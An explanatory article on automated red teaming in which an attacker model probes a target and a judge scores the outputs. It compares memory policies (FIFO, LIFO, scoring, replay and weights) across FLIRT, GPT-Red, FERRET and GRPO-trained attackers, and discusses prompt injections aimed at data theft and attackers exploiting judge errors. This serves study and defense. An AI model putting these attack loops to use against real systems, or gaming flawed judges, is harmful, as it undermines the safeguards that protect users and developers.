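# How an automated attacker's memory policy shapes which failures it finds

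## What does an automated attacker do, and what does it remember?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose so that its makers learn of its faults before someone else exploits them. People first red-teamed language models by hand, typing prompts at a chatbot until it insulted someone, leaked private data or gave help it should have refused. In automated red teaming, a second language model, called the attacker, writes the prompts. The model under test, called the target, responds, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge is usually a trained classifier or another language model, but it can also be a short program that scans the output for a social security number.

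In each turn, the attacker model writes an attack, the target model responds, and the judge scores the response. If the attack worked, the system may store it, perhaps dropping an older one to make room, and the stored attacks help produce the next one. The memory policy is the set of rules for storing, dropping and reusing attacks. It affects which failures a run finds, because an attacker that builds on its past successes tends to produce similar attacks.

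### From a fixed pool to a loop

The forerunner of these systems had a memory but could not add to it. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and also used Gopher as the attacker. They began without any examples. They gave the attacker the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and sampled continuations until they had half a million distinct questions. Their judge, a classifier for offensive text, flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies, which gave them 18,444 questions that had drawn an offensive answer.

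For each new question, the researchers then drew five old ones from the pool of half a million, wrote them into the prompt as the first items of the list, and had the attacker model continue it. An old attack used this way is called an exemplar, and the model imitates it without any change to its weights. The draw favoured questions that had worked. A question's chance of selection was proportional to e^(r/T), where r was the classifier's probability that the reply to it was offensive and T, the temperature, was 1/10.

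At that temperature, a question with r = 0.9 is e^8 times, or about 3,000 times, as likely to be drawn as one with r = 0.1. In a simplified case where every failing question scored 0.9 and every other question 0.1, failing questions would make up less than 4% of the pool but about 99% of the exemplars. A higher temperature weakens this preference, and a very high one makes the draw nearly uniform. Each prompt gets its own random draw of five exemplars, so the attacker model sees different ones from prompt to prompt. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the first half million had, at a similar level of diversity.

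Perez and colleagues called this stochastic few-shot generation. Its limit is that nothing comes back: the new questions, however good, never join the pool. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, point out that if the first pool holds no effective attacks, no choice of temperature will produce any. (The limit has a good side, since a pool that never changes cannot grow narrower from one round to the next.)

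FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming) feeds an attacker model's successful prompts back to it as examples. The attacker starts with a handful of human-written exemplars and generates a new prompt from them. The target model, an image generator in most of the experiments, produces an image from that prompt, and two classifiers check the image for unsafe content. The new prompt can replace an exemplar only if at least one classifier flags the image. The attacker then uses the updated set to write its next prompt. Mehrabi and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which exemplar to replace, and the choice of rule affected both how often the attacks succeeded and how repetitive they were.

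Feedback also lets the judge's mistakes affect later attacks. Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased. In a single pass, a wrong verdict corrupts only one data point, but in a loop, a false alarm can become an exemplar, and the attacker model will then imitate an attack that never worked. If the judge overlooks a success, the attacker can't build on it.

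### Three decisions and four places

A memory policy determines which attacks the attacker stores, which it removes, and which it reuses. These decisions are separable, and the two methods above select attacks at different stages. Stochastic few-shot generation stores every attack, including failures, and removes none. It selects only at reuse, when a weak attack still has a small chance of being chosen. FLIRT is strict about what it stores and has to choose what to remove, but it puts every stored exemplar into every prompt.

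An attacker can store past successes in four places, and its prompt is the smallest. In FLIRT's main experiments, the prompt had room for four exemplars besides the instruction, so the rule for replacing them matters a lot there.

An archive is a store outside the prompt, often divided into cells by kind of attack, from which the system selects entries. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes Google's central catalogue of attacks, which come from human testers, automated attackers, outside researchers in a rewards programme and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check it for duplicates and file it by technique and impact. A generator then produces variants, which are used mainly to train and test Google's defences. The catalogue fits the definition of an archive, but Gavish does not describe it as steering the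 next round of automated attacks.

Attackers that learn by training use the other two places, a replay buffer and the model's weights. A replay buffer holds past attacks and the rewards they earned, and the attacker model trains on them repeatedly. Without a buffer, each batch of attacks is discarded after it updates the weights, which are then the only memory. The simplest form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward, works this way. Perez and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. Their trained attacker drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, but one word appeared in 78% of its questions, an early case of mode collapse.

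Where the memory is stored also affects how easily an evaluator can check it. The evaluator can print the exemplars in a prompt or count the entries in an archive, but the only way to learn what an attacker's weights have retained is to have the attacker write attacks and examine them.

### The loops that developers run

Researchers at Amazon developed FLIRT. In the technical report on its Nova models, Amazon (2025) describes an adapted version that starts from seed prompts which human evaluators had identified as likely to cause a violation. For each of Amazon's responsible AI dimensions, such as safety, fairness and privacy, the attacker model receives some of the seeds and writes more prompts. Amazon evaluates the responses and uses the successful prompts in the next round, for a chosen number of rounds. According to the later report on the Nova 2 models, Amazon still used the loop and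 had upgraded it to test several languages, several kinds of media, and agents, which are models that act through tools.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that keeps its memory of past attempts in its weights. OpenAI trains it by reinforcement learning, on its failures as well as its successes, to attack the company's browser agent. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material, such as an email or a web page, that a model reads while doing something else. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a candidate to a simulator, read how the agent would have behaved, and revise the candidate.

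The fullest account from any developer concerns its successor. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, set out a training loop in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time:

1. The system picks a task and one defender model from a varied set.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, such as a tool's output, and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
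3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, reads the results, edits, and submits one final attack. The system discards the trial calls.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker's reward is then zero.
5. The system inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue its task.
6. It works out rewards for both sides: the attacker's for causing the failure, the defender's for completing its original task.
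7. Both models' weights change accordingly.

Drafting gives GPT-Red a short memory within each attempt, containing its own files and the defender's reactions. Lasting memory comes from the last step, when GPT-Red submits its final attack. A draft that worked but was not submitted gets no reward, so what enters the lasting memory depends on which attack GPT-Red chooses to submit.

The two kinds of memory can also work together. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 three times each in a set-up that carries lessons from one attempt to the next and lets the attacker choose which task to try. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the hard ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. Since both could carry lessons forward, the difference most likely comes from what training had put into their weights,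 though ten tasks is a small sample.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, one of its production models. Other developers say less about how their attackers work. Google DeepMind (2025) says an automated system constantly attacks Gemini, and Anthropic publishes results from Shade, an adaptive attack tool made by the security firm Gray Swan.

### Success rate, diversity and coverage

The usual score for a run is the attack success rate (ASR). Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, define it as the proportion of inputs that led to a failed response. They add that the rate can change between sessions and means little if the inputs do not suit the application.

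The definition leaves open what counts as one attempt. Wallace and colleagues use ASR in one experiment for the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded, and in another for the average over all attempts. The two figures can differ widely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark, strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower measured rate suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, or that later attempts are too similar to earlier ones to add much chance of success.

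The attacker's success rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Shade succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on.

An attacker that finds a hundred different failures can have the same ASR as one that finds the same failure a hundred times. Telling them apart requires a measure of diversity, meaning how much the attacks differ from one another. Perez and colleagues used Self-BLEU, which scores how much the word sequences in one attack recur in the others, so a lower score means more variety. Mehrabi and colleagues reported the percentage of prompts that were not repeats. Both measures compare wording, so they can treat a reworded version of the same attack as new. Wallace and colleagues made diversity an explicit goal for GPT-Red, but they found strong diversity within a single environment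 by reading through its attacks.

Coverage is a stricter measure, defined as the share of items on a stated list for which the run found at least one success. It can't be calculated until somebody writes the list, which could contain either attack families or failure categories. An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way, whatever their wording or topic. A failure category is a kind of bad outcome in the target, whatever attack produced it.

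In an invented example, an evaluator tests a pharmacy's chatbot. The evaluator lists four attack families: posing as staff, role-play, switching languages, and hiding instructions in an uploaded document. The evaluator also lists four failure categories: revealing a customer's data, giving unsafe dosage advice, insulting a customer, and granting a refund without authority. Two runs make 200 attempts each, and each run produces 50 successes.

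| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 25% | 25% |
| How the attacks worked | all 50 posed as staff | all four families |
| What went wrong | all four categories | all 50 revealed customer data |
| Coverage of attack families | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Coverage of failure categories | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Run A would probably do well on Self-BLEU, since questions about refunds and questions about doses share few words. Yet one repair, teaching the chatbot to ignore claims to be staff, might stop all 50 attacks, and the other three families would still be untested. Run B explores one leak thoroughly but provides no information about dosage advice.

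Amazon's report separates attack techniques from failure categories (the responsible-AI dimensions). Its human testers developed more than 300 techniques, while its automated loop works through the dimensions one by one. The loop is therefore designed to try every failure category on Amazon's list, but Amazon describes no rule that would make it try every technique.

### How early finds decide later ones

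Suppose an attacker's prompt holds four exemplars, three that use role-play and one that poses as staff, and both families of attack work equally well. On each turn, the attacker picks one exemplar at random and writes a new attack from the same family. The new attack succeeds and replaces one of the four exemplars, also picked at random. Eventually, all four exemplars will belong to the same family by chance. The chance that this family is role-play is three in four, the same as its share at the start. If role-play takes over, posing as staff cannot return unless the attacker model reinvents it.

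If one rule changes, so that a new attack may replace only an exemplar of its own family, the split stays at three to one throughout the run. The attacker, the target and the judge are the same as before.

In the example, copying and replacement are enough to eliminate a family, even when no attack works better than another. Real attacker models blend and vary their exemplars instead of copying them, and one family usually does work better than another, which speeds up the takeover. The example also shows how much can depend on the starting material. In a loop like Amazon's, which begins with prompts that people found, the attacker model has to invent any family missing from the seeds, and until it does, the memory has no examples of that family to imitate.

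## What happens when memory keeps the newest attacks, or the highest-scoring ones?

A FLIRT prompt starts with four human-written seeds as exemplars, and a new successful attack can enter only by replacing one of the four. Mehrabi and colleagues tried four replacement rules, based on the order in which attacks arrived, the judge's scores, or both.

### Four rules for replacing an exemplar

Under first in, first out (FIFO), each new success joins the end of the exemplar queue and the oldest exemplar drops out, so after four successes all the human-written seeds are gone. Mehrabi and colleagues expected this to cause trouble because later prompts might drift from what the seed writers intended and stop working.

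Under last in, first out (LIFO), the exemplars form a stack. Each new success replaces the top exemplar, and the three seeds below it never change. The memory therefore holds only one of the attacker's own successes at a time.

The scoring rule compares whole lists of exemplars. Suppose the prompt holds a list X of m exemplars. When a new attack succeeds, the system builds m alternative lists, each with the new attack in place of a different old one. It then keeps whichever of the m + 1 lists, including the original, has the highest value of

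Score(X) = λ₁O₁(X) + λ₂O₂(X) + … + λₙOₙ(X)

Each O is an objective, and each λ is a weight that the evaluator chooses. The effectiveness objective adds up, over the exemplars, the probabilities that two image classifiers gave for the resulting picture being unsafe: NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which detects inappropriate images more generally. The diversity objective adds up 1 − Sim(x, y) over every pair of exemplars x and y. Sim measures how close two prompts are in meaning, using the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model computes from each prompt). A third objective favours prompts whose wording a toxicity classifier rates as harmless, since such prompts can get past a filter that checks only the text.

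If effectiveness is the only objective, the new attack replaces the lowest-scoring exemplar if it scores higher. If diversity also counts, the attacker has to compare whole lists, because how much an exemplar adds to diversity depends on the other three. In either case the old list is one of the candidates, so the memory's score cannot fall.

In Scoring-LIFO, a new success overwrites the top exemplar in the stack if that improves the score, and the three below stay fixed. Because a very high-scoring attack could stay at the top indefinitely, Mehrabi and colleagues made the attacker overwrite the top exemplar with its newest prompt after four iterations without a change (five in their experiment on text), even if the score goes down.

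All four rules work with any definition of failure that a judge can apply. For example, Amazon also used its adapted loop on the Nova models to look for false refusals, in which a model wrongly turns down a harmless request.

### Two attack families under each rule

To see how the rules differ, suppose the four exemplars, from oldest to newest, belong to attack families A, A, B and B. Each new attack copies the family of one exemplar picked at random, and both families succeed equally often.

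FIFO always ends with a single family. Each family starts with two exemplars, but B is more likely to take over because its exemplars are newer and will stay in the queue longer. The oldest exemplar stays for one more success, the next for two, the next for three, and the newest for four. A family's chance of taking over is the sum of these numbers for its exemplars, divided by the total of 10. For B, that is (3 + 4)/10, or 0.7.

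After the next success, the queue is equally likely to be A, B, B, B or A, B, B, A. B's weights add up to 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so their average is 0.7, which matches the earlier figure.

LIFO never settles on a single family, because the lower three exemplars stay A, A, B and only the top one changes. The next attack is B with probability 1/2 if the top exemplar is B, and 1/4 if it is A. In the long run, a third of the attacks belong to B, which is also B's share of the three fixed exemplars.

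Neither of these rules uses scores. For the scoring rule, suppose attacks from A score 0.8, attacks from B score 0.6, and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. If effectiveness is the only objective, a new A replaces a B, but a new B can't replace anything. While two Bs remain, half of the successes come from A, so the first B lasts for two successes on average. After that, three quarters come from A, and the remaining B lasts for another 4/3 on average. Memory therefore loses its last B after an average of 10/3 successes, even though every attack from B succeeded.

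Under scoring-LIFO, the first A takes the top place, and no B can then replace it on score. B still makes up slightly over a quarter of all attacks because of the fixed B below the top place and the occasional forced replacement.

Adding the diversity objective can keep B in memory. Suppose λ₁ is 1, and the dissimilarity is 1 between exemplars of different families and 0 between exemplars of the same family.

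| Exemplars | Effectiveness | Pairs from different families | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 + 4λ₂ |
| A, A, A, B | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 + 3λ₂ |
| A, A, A, A | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

Replacing one of two Bs gains 0.2 in effectiveness and costs λ₂ in diversity, so both Bs survive if λ₂ is above 0.2. Replacing the last B gains the same 0.2 but costs 3λ₂, so one B survives if λ₂ is between about 0.067 and 0.2. Below that, the diversity term makes no difference to which family wins. (Mehrabi and colleagues describe the diversity objective as an average over pairs, but their formula is a sum. With an average over the six pairs, the thresholds would be 0.4 and 1.2.)

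The thresholds also grow with the gap between the families' scores. If B scored 0.4 instead of 0.2 below A, λ₂ would have to be twice as large to protect it. A weight that protects a family scoring slightly below the top one may therefore be too small to protect a much weaker family, and an evaluator doesn't know the gaps before the run.

The example leaves out several things. Real scores vary from image to image, the order of exemplars affects what a language model writes, and one attack can belong partly to two families. The most important omission is mutation. Real attacker models sometimes write an attack from a family absent from the prompt, and the memory rules differ greatly in how they handle it.

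Suppose all four exemplars are from family A when the attacker model finds a successful attack from a new family, C. Under FIFO, C enters as the newest exemplar and has a 40% chance of eventually filling the queue if no other family appears. Under LIFO, C takes the top place, but the next success copies it only a quarter of the time and otherwise overwrites it. A newcomer produces a third of a copy on average, so its family almost never develops. Under scoring, C can't enter if it scores 0.7 and the A exemplars score 0.8. If C scores 0.9, it enters and replaces every A after about seven more successes.

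A FIFO run can therefore end with almost any kind of attack, while a LIFO run's attacks stay similar to its seeds. A scoring run shifts toward the attacks the judge rates highest and drops the rest.

### Results on image generators

Mehrabi and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, as the attacker. The targets were the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4 and four versions of Safe Stable Diffusion, with protection ranging from weak to max. Each rule ran for 1,000 iterations from each of three seed sets. An attack succeeded if either of two classifiers put the probability that the image was unsafe at 0.5 or higher. For comparison, the researchers also ran stochastic few-shot generation, a method from Perez and colleagues that draws exemplars from a fixed pool.

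These are the averages on the unprotected target, with effectiveness as the only objective in the scoring rules:

| Rule | ASR | Unique prompts | Different successful prompts per 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 54.2% | 40.3% | at most 403 |
| LIFO | 63.1% | 94.2% | 573 to 631 |
| Scoring | 85.2% | 57.1% | 423 to 571 |
| Scoring-LIFO | 69.7% | 97.3% | 670 to 697 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 33.6% | 97.8% | 314 to 336 |

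The last column is calculated from the other two, taking "unique prompts" to mean the number of different prompts per hundred attacks. Scoring had 852 successes in 1,000 attacks but produced only 571 different prompts, so at most 571 different prompts can have worked. LIFO produced 942 different prompts and had 369 failures, so at least 573 different prompts worked, even if every failure came from a different prompt.

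Scoring has by far the highest ASR, but it found fewer different successful prompts than scoring-LIFO, and no more than LIFO. The gap is wider on the medium-protection target, where scoring reached 90.8% ASR with 30.8% unique prompts. It therefore found at most 308 different successful prompts per 1,000 attacks, while scoring-LIFO found at least 514. On the other three targets the possible ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the published percentages which rule found more. Mehrabi and colleagues say scoring repeats itself because the attacker finds one strong prompt and then writes the same or similar ones again.

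All the feedback rules had a higher ASR than stochastic few-shot generation on every target. Among the four rules, scoring had the highest ASR on every target except the most protected, where FIFO reached 46.7% and scoring 41.0%. That difference is weak evidence for FIFO, because the standard deviations across the three seed sets were 21.4 and 11.9 points. LIFO's lead over FIFO on the unprotected target is also uncertain, since LIFO's standard deviation there was 26.7 points. Scoring's lead is more certain on the strong-protection target, where it averaged 84.6% with a standard deviation of only 1.9 points.

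LIFO got steadily worse as protection increased, from 63.1% on the plain target to 33.3% on the most protected. A likely reason is that three of its four exemplars are always seeds, which stay in the prompt even when they fail against the target. The choice of seeds also mattered for scoring, but less. In a separate test on plain Stable Diffusion, Mehrabi and colleagues began with seeds that produced no unsafe images, and both scoring and scoring-LIFO still exceeded 40%. With two unsafe seeds among the four, scoring exceeded 90%. Scoring-LIFO also keeps three of its seeds, so a stack can still work with fixed seeds, at least against an unprotected model.

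Attacks found against one version usually worked on the others, especially on less protected ones. With scoring, 99.4% of the successful prompts found against the strong-protection target also worked on plain Stable Diffusion, while 72.1% of those found against plain Stable Diffusion worked on the strong-protection target. A memory filled during one test can thus give the next test a head start while also carrying over the same attack families.

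### Other attacker models, filters and text

With a different attacker model, the ASR ranking mostly held, but the diversity ranking often changed. These tests used one seed set each, so single results may be due to chance. When BLOOM, a 3-billion-parameter language model, was the attacker, scoring had the highest ASR on all five targets. On the weak-protection target it reached 86.6%, but only 3.9% of its prompts were unique, or about 39 different prompts in 1,000 attacks. With the 7-billion-parameter Falcon, scoring reached 82.2% on the plain target with 98.1% unique prompts, and more than 90% of its prompts were unique on four of the five targets. Scoring-LIFO had the highest ASR against medium protection.

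Whether scoring produces literal repeats therefore depends partly on how closely the attacker model copies its input. GPT-Neo and BLOOM are small and old by today's standards, so the repetition in the main results may overstate how often a modern attacker would write the same sentence twice. Those results are weaker evidence about whether a modern attacker would stay within one family.

FIFO was the least predictable of the rules. When Mehrabi and colleagues turned on Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter, FIFO's ASR on the most protected target was 77.7%, compared with 23.4% for scoring, but only 17.5% of its prompts were unique. On the weak-protection target, its ASR was 80.9%, with 5.8% unique prompts. In both cases the queue had apparently filled with near-copies of a prompt that happened to work, as in the two-family example. Against medium protection with the filter on, however,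 FIFO's ASR was only 17.3%.

The text experiment narrowed the gaps. The target was GPT-Neo itself, and ToxiGen, a classifier for toxic language, was the judge.

| Rule | ASR | Unique prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 38.8% | 93.8% |
| LIFO | 46.2% | 94.4% |
| Scoring | 50.9% | 84.8% |
| Scoring-LIFO | 52.4% | 95.3% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 9.9% | 100.0% |

Scoring-LIFO and scoring had similar attack success rates here, but scoring-LIFO's attacks were less repetitive. With only one seed set, the 1.5-point difference in success rate is too small to favour either rule.

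### Paying for diversity in the score

Scoring can also reward diversity directly. Mehrabi and colleagues fixed λ₁ at 1 and raised λ₂, the weight on dissimilarity between exemplars. The share of unique prompts rose and the ASR fell, the trade-off expected from the two-family example.

A second objective can strongly steer the attacker, as happens when an objective for harmless wording replaces the one for diversity. On plain Stable Diffusion, giving it a weight of 0.5 cut the share of prompts with toxic wording from 82.7% to 6.7%, and the ASR fell from 93.2% to 53.6%. On the weak-protection target, the share of toxic prompts fell from 43.6% to zero, while the ASR rose from 84.7% to 98.2%. A second objective usually lowers the ASR, but it can also push the attacker towards attacks that work better.

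The diversity term compares a new attack only with the four exemplars in the prompt. If a family dropped out 500 iterations earlier, the term rewards its return as much as it would reward a new family. The attacker could therefore keep a good diversity score by alternating between a few families.

The percentage of unique prompts is a weak check on this, since a reworded attack counts as new. In the two-family example, LIFO could score 100% by wording every attack differently without ever leaving families A and B. The measure also counts failed attacks, so stochastic few-shot generation can have 97.8% unique prompts even though two thirds of them failed. Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the wording of each attack with that of its most similar seed, and found that many attacks had little overlap. This makes it less likely that the attacks simply copied the seeds' wording, but they could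 still have reused the seeds' attack families.

### When the judge also chooses the exemplars

Comparing scoring with the other rules by ASR is a problem because the same two classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, determine which attacks scoring keeps in memory and which attacks count as successes. FIFO and LIFO use the classifiers only to tell success from failure. Scoring also selects for the prompts that the classifiers rate most confidently as unsafe, including any that they rate wrongly.

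The rules also differ in how long a false alarm stays in the prompt. Under LIFO, it leaves at the next success, and under FIFO, it leaves after four more successes. Under scoring, a false alarm with a very high score may stay until the end of the run.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the effect of judge errors by flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the classifiers' verdicts at random. Scoring still had the highest ASR, at 89.0%, 87.9% and 77.6% respectively. FIFO's ASR was 39.0%, 72.6% and 39.6%, another sign of how much its results vary by chance. Real classifiers also make systematic errors, which an attacker can find and return to. Random errors are an easier test because they don't favour any particular kind of prompt, so the attacker can't learn to exploit them.

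These two classifiers can make large errors. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues at the company White Circle, 2026) compared common image judges with human labels on pictures from commercial image generators. On nudity in images from DALL·E 3, an OpenAI model, NudeNet caught 8% of the violations that humans confirmed. Q16 caught 57%, but only 27% of the images it flagged were real violations. These generators are newer and better guarded than Stable Diffusion v1-4, and Q16 covers much more than nudity, so the figures don't carry over directly to FLIRT, but they do show that the classifiers' mistakes are far from random.

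Kharlapenko and colleagues also trained an attacker against such a judge. In one run, NudeNet counted 17 of 33 prompts as successful, but a judge calibrated against human labels accepted only 3 of the 990 images. FLIRT's scoring rule optimises much less strongly than training does, since it only swaps exemplars, but it also favours prompts that the classifiers score highly. Some of scoring's lead over FIFO and LIFO may therefore come from exploiting the classifiers' errors. Mehrabi and colleagues did not have people label the images, so that share is unknown.

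In September 2026, Ma, Han and colleagues tested the scoring rule again in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, using several judges and newer targets. The rule served as a baseline for their own attacker, AdvPIE. They changed the score to favour prompts that look harmless but produce harmful images. An attack counted only if the prompt passed a text filter and the judge flagged at least one of three images.

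FLIRT's ASR on the image generator FLUX depended heavily on the judge. It was 49.3% with Google's Gemma model, 40.5% with LLaVA Guard, and 0.9% with Google's SafeSearch, which looks mainly for adult content and violence. Three human annotators also assessed a sample. At least two of them judged the attack a success in 5% of cases, and at least one did in 30.5%. Their standard was stricter in one respect, because the prompt also had to look harmless to a person.

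The choice of judge also changed how the attackers ranked. With Gemma as the judge, FLIRT beat ART, a rival attacker that needs its own training, on all four open models that Ma and colleagues tested. By majority vote of human judges, FLIRT fell slightly behind ART on FLUX and on one of the safety-trained models. Ma and colleagues ran FLIRT only with its scoring rule, so their results don't show how its four rules rank.

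### The four rules on language models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best outside evidence for that order in *Be a Multitude to Itself*. They reran all four rules against seven language models, using GPT-3.5 as both attacker and judge, and reviewed borderline verdicts by hand. In a check on 240 responses, the judge agreed with people 92% of the time.

Li and colleagues measured diversity using Self-BLEU and semantic diversity. They averaged Self-BLEU over sequences of one to five words, and lower values mean more variety. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of attacks, so higher values mean more variety. Both measures cover all the attacks from a run, while FLIRT's diversity term covers only the four in the prompt.

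| Rule | Mean ASR on seven targets | ASR on GPT-3.5, three seed sets | Self-BLEU | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 47% | 51% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| LIFO | 33% | 31% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Scoring | 44% | 58% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Scoring-LIFO | 32% | 45% | 0.77 | 0.33 |

The means in the first column are calculated from the seven published rates for each rule. Li and colleagues report 32% for LIFO and 45% for scoring, each one point off the mean of their own figures, but the difference doesn't affect the ranking. The last three columns are averages over three seed sets with GPT-3.5 as the target.

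FIFO and scoring are close together at the top, and the two stack rules, LIFO and scoring-LIFO, rank below them. In FLIRT's text experiment, the order was nearly the reverse, with scoring-LIFO first and FIFO last. The order also varied by target: LIFO had the lowest ASR of the four on Llama-2-13b, at 12%, and the highest on Vicuna-13b, at 42%.

The diversity results are more surprising. In FLIRT's main experiment, scoring produced repeated prompts, while the stack rules' prompts were almost all unique. Here scoring has the best average on both diversity measures, and LIFO has the worst Self-BLEU. With the first seed set, LIFO's Self-BLEU was 0.94 and its semantic diversity 0.14, so its attacks were close to paraphrases of one another, though every one could still have been unique by FLIRT's count. One would expect such similar attacks from a rule that shows the attacker the same three exemplars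 every time.

The scoring results need a different explanation. GPT-3.5 writes better than GPT-Neo and may copy its exemplars less literally. The runs on the three seed sets also lasted only 240 iterations, compared with FLIRT's 1,000, so the attacker had less time to converge. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

The choice of seeds affected diversity as much as the choice of rule did. FIFO's Self-BLEU was 0.91 with the first seed set and 0.59 with the third. With the second set, scoring had the lowest semantic diversity of the four rules, and LIFO had the highest, although its wording was among the most repetitive. Scoring's one clear advantage in this study was its steady success rate, which was 57%, 58% and 59% across the seed sets, while FIFO's fell to 38% with one set.

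### FLIRT against a longer memory

*FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) also compares FLIRT with a successor that FLIRT's lead author has since developed at Meta. The new attacker logs every opening message it tries, labelled as a success or failure, and samples from this log when it writes the next one. It then develops each opening into a conversation of up to three turns that can include images. The paper doesn't say which of the four rules its FLIRT baseline used, so the results apply to FLIRT in general and not to FIFO, LIFO or scoring in particular.

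FLIRT's attack success rate was 12.8% against Llama Maverick, 9.8% against Claude Haiku and 12.1% against GPT-4o. FERRET's rates against the same models were 21.7%, 15.3% and 18.7%. These rates are far below those in the original FLIRT experiments, which used weaker targets and different judges. FLIRT's attacks were slightly more diverse than FERRET's on all three targets. On Llama Maverick, for example, their average cosine distance was 0.266, compared with 0.252 for FERRET.

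Most of FERRET's advantage seems to come from the extra turns. When the Meta team limited it to one turn, its attack success rate on Llama Maverick was 13.7%, less than one percentage point above FLIRT's, and its diversity was 0.275. Human experts labelled 250 single-turn attacks from each system and judged 15 of FERRET's (6%) and 12 of FLIRT's (4.8%) successful, a difference that could easily be chance. With one turn, FERRET's random sampling from a log of everything it had tried worked about as well as FLIRT's few exemplars.

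The mix of successes and failures that the attacker sampled from the log mattered more. In the main experiment it sampled both, each with its label, and FERRET's ASR was 21.7%. The ASR rose to 33.0% when Mehrabi and colleagues at Meta let it sample only successes, and fell to 16.2% when it sampled only failures.

FERRET did worse when shown failures, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that a low-scoring example helped their own attacker, RTPE. RTPE keeps every attack in a pool and shows the attacker model one high-scoring and one low-scoring example, along with a passage of poetry to vary the style. Its attack success rate against GPT-3.5 was 80%. The rate fell to 63% without the low-scoring example, and to 68% when a second high-scoring example replaced it.

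The proportions of strong and weak attacks in the examples may explain the difference, because the attacker model can learn from a contrast only if it sees both sides. RTPE always pairs a failure or weak attack with a strong one. FERRET samples at random from a log where about six in seven entries are failures, judging by its single-turn ASR, so a sample may contain no successes.

Attacks on image generators offer some further evidence that strong examples matter. AdvPIE keeps a list of its highest-scoring successes and shows them to its attacker model, together with a comparison of the two latest attempts. In a test on one category of content, removing this guidance cut the ASR from 37.7% to 21.8%, while removing all of the judge's feedback cut it only to 27.3%. Ma and colleagues suggest that, without successful examples, the attacker drifts towards prompts that are ineffective or too explicit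 to pass the filter.

Three separate systems had higher ASR when the attacker model could see its best past attacks. The effect on variety is less clear. Li and colleagues found that replacing RTPE's low-scoring example with a second high-scoring one made the attacks more alike, with Self-BLEU rising from 0.39 to 0.44. The Meta team reports no diversity figures for its successes-only sample, so many of the successes behind the 11-point gain in ASR could be repeats of the same attack.

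## Why does an attacker trained on its own successes repeat itself?

FLIRT's scoring rule produces repeats because a strong exemplar can stay in the prompt, where the attacker model keeps imitating it. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs no exemplars because its memory of past successes is in its weights. It still converges on a few attacks or attack families, sometimes on a single prompt, while continuing to succeed. Researchers call this mode collapse.

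Each attack receives a numerical reward based on the judge's verdict. What the attacker remembers depends on how training uses that reward to change the probability of writing similar attacks.

### Scoring each attack against its group

Many recent attackers use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same harmful request, and each attack receives an advantage:

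A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attack's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks, two of them succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 2/16, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is about 0.331. Each success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or about 2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38. Other numbers of successes give these values:

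| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 14 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

The advantage depends only on the rewards. If both successes in the first example used role-play, role-play becomes more likely, and the 14 failures become slightly less likely whether they repeated an old idea or tried a new one. If every attack in a group succeeds, a new kind of attack in that group has zero advantage. Failures also count more relative to successes as the attacker improves. With 14 successes out of 16, a failure counts seven times as much as a success, so training heavily penalizes an attacker with a reliable method for trying something that doesn't work.

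In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained attackers with this method, using graded scores from a judge instead of a 1 or 0. Their best attacker, which could take up to five turns, succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 90% and 91% of the requests in two benchmarks. During training, however, their attackers came to rely on a narrow set of framings.

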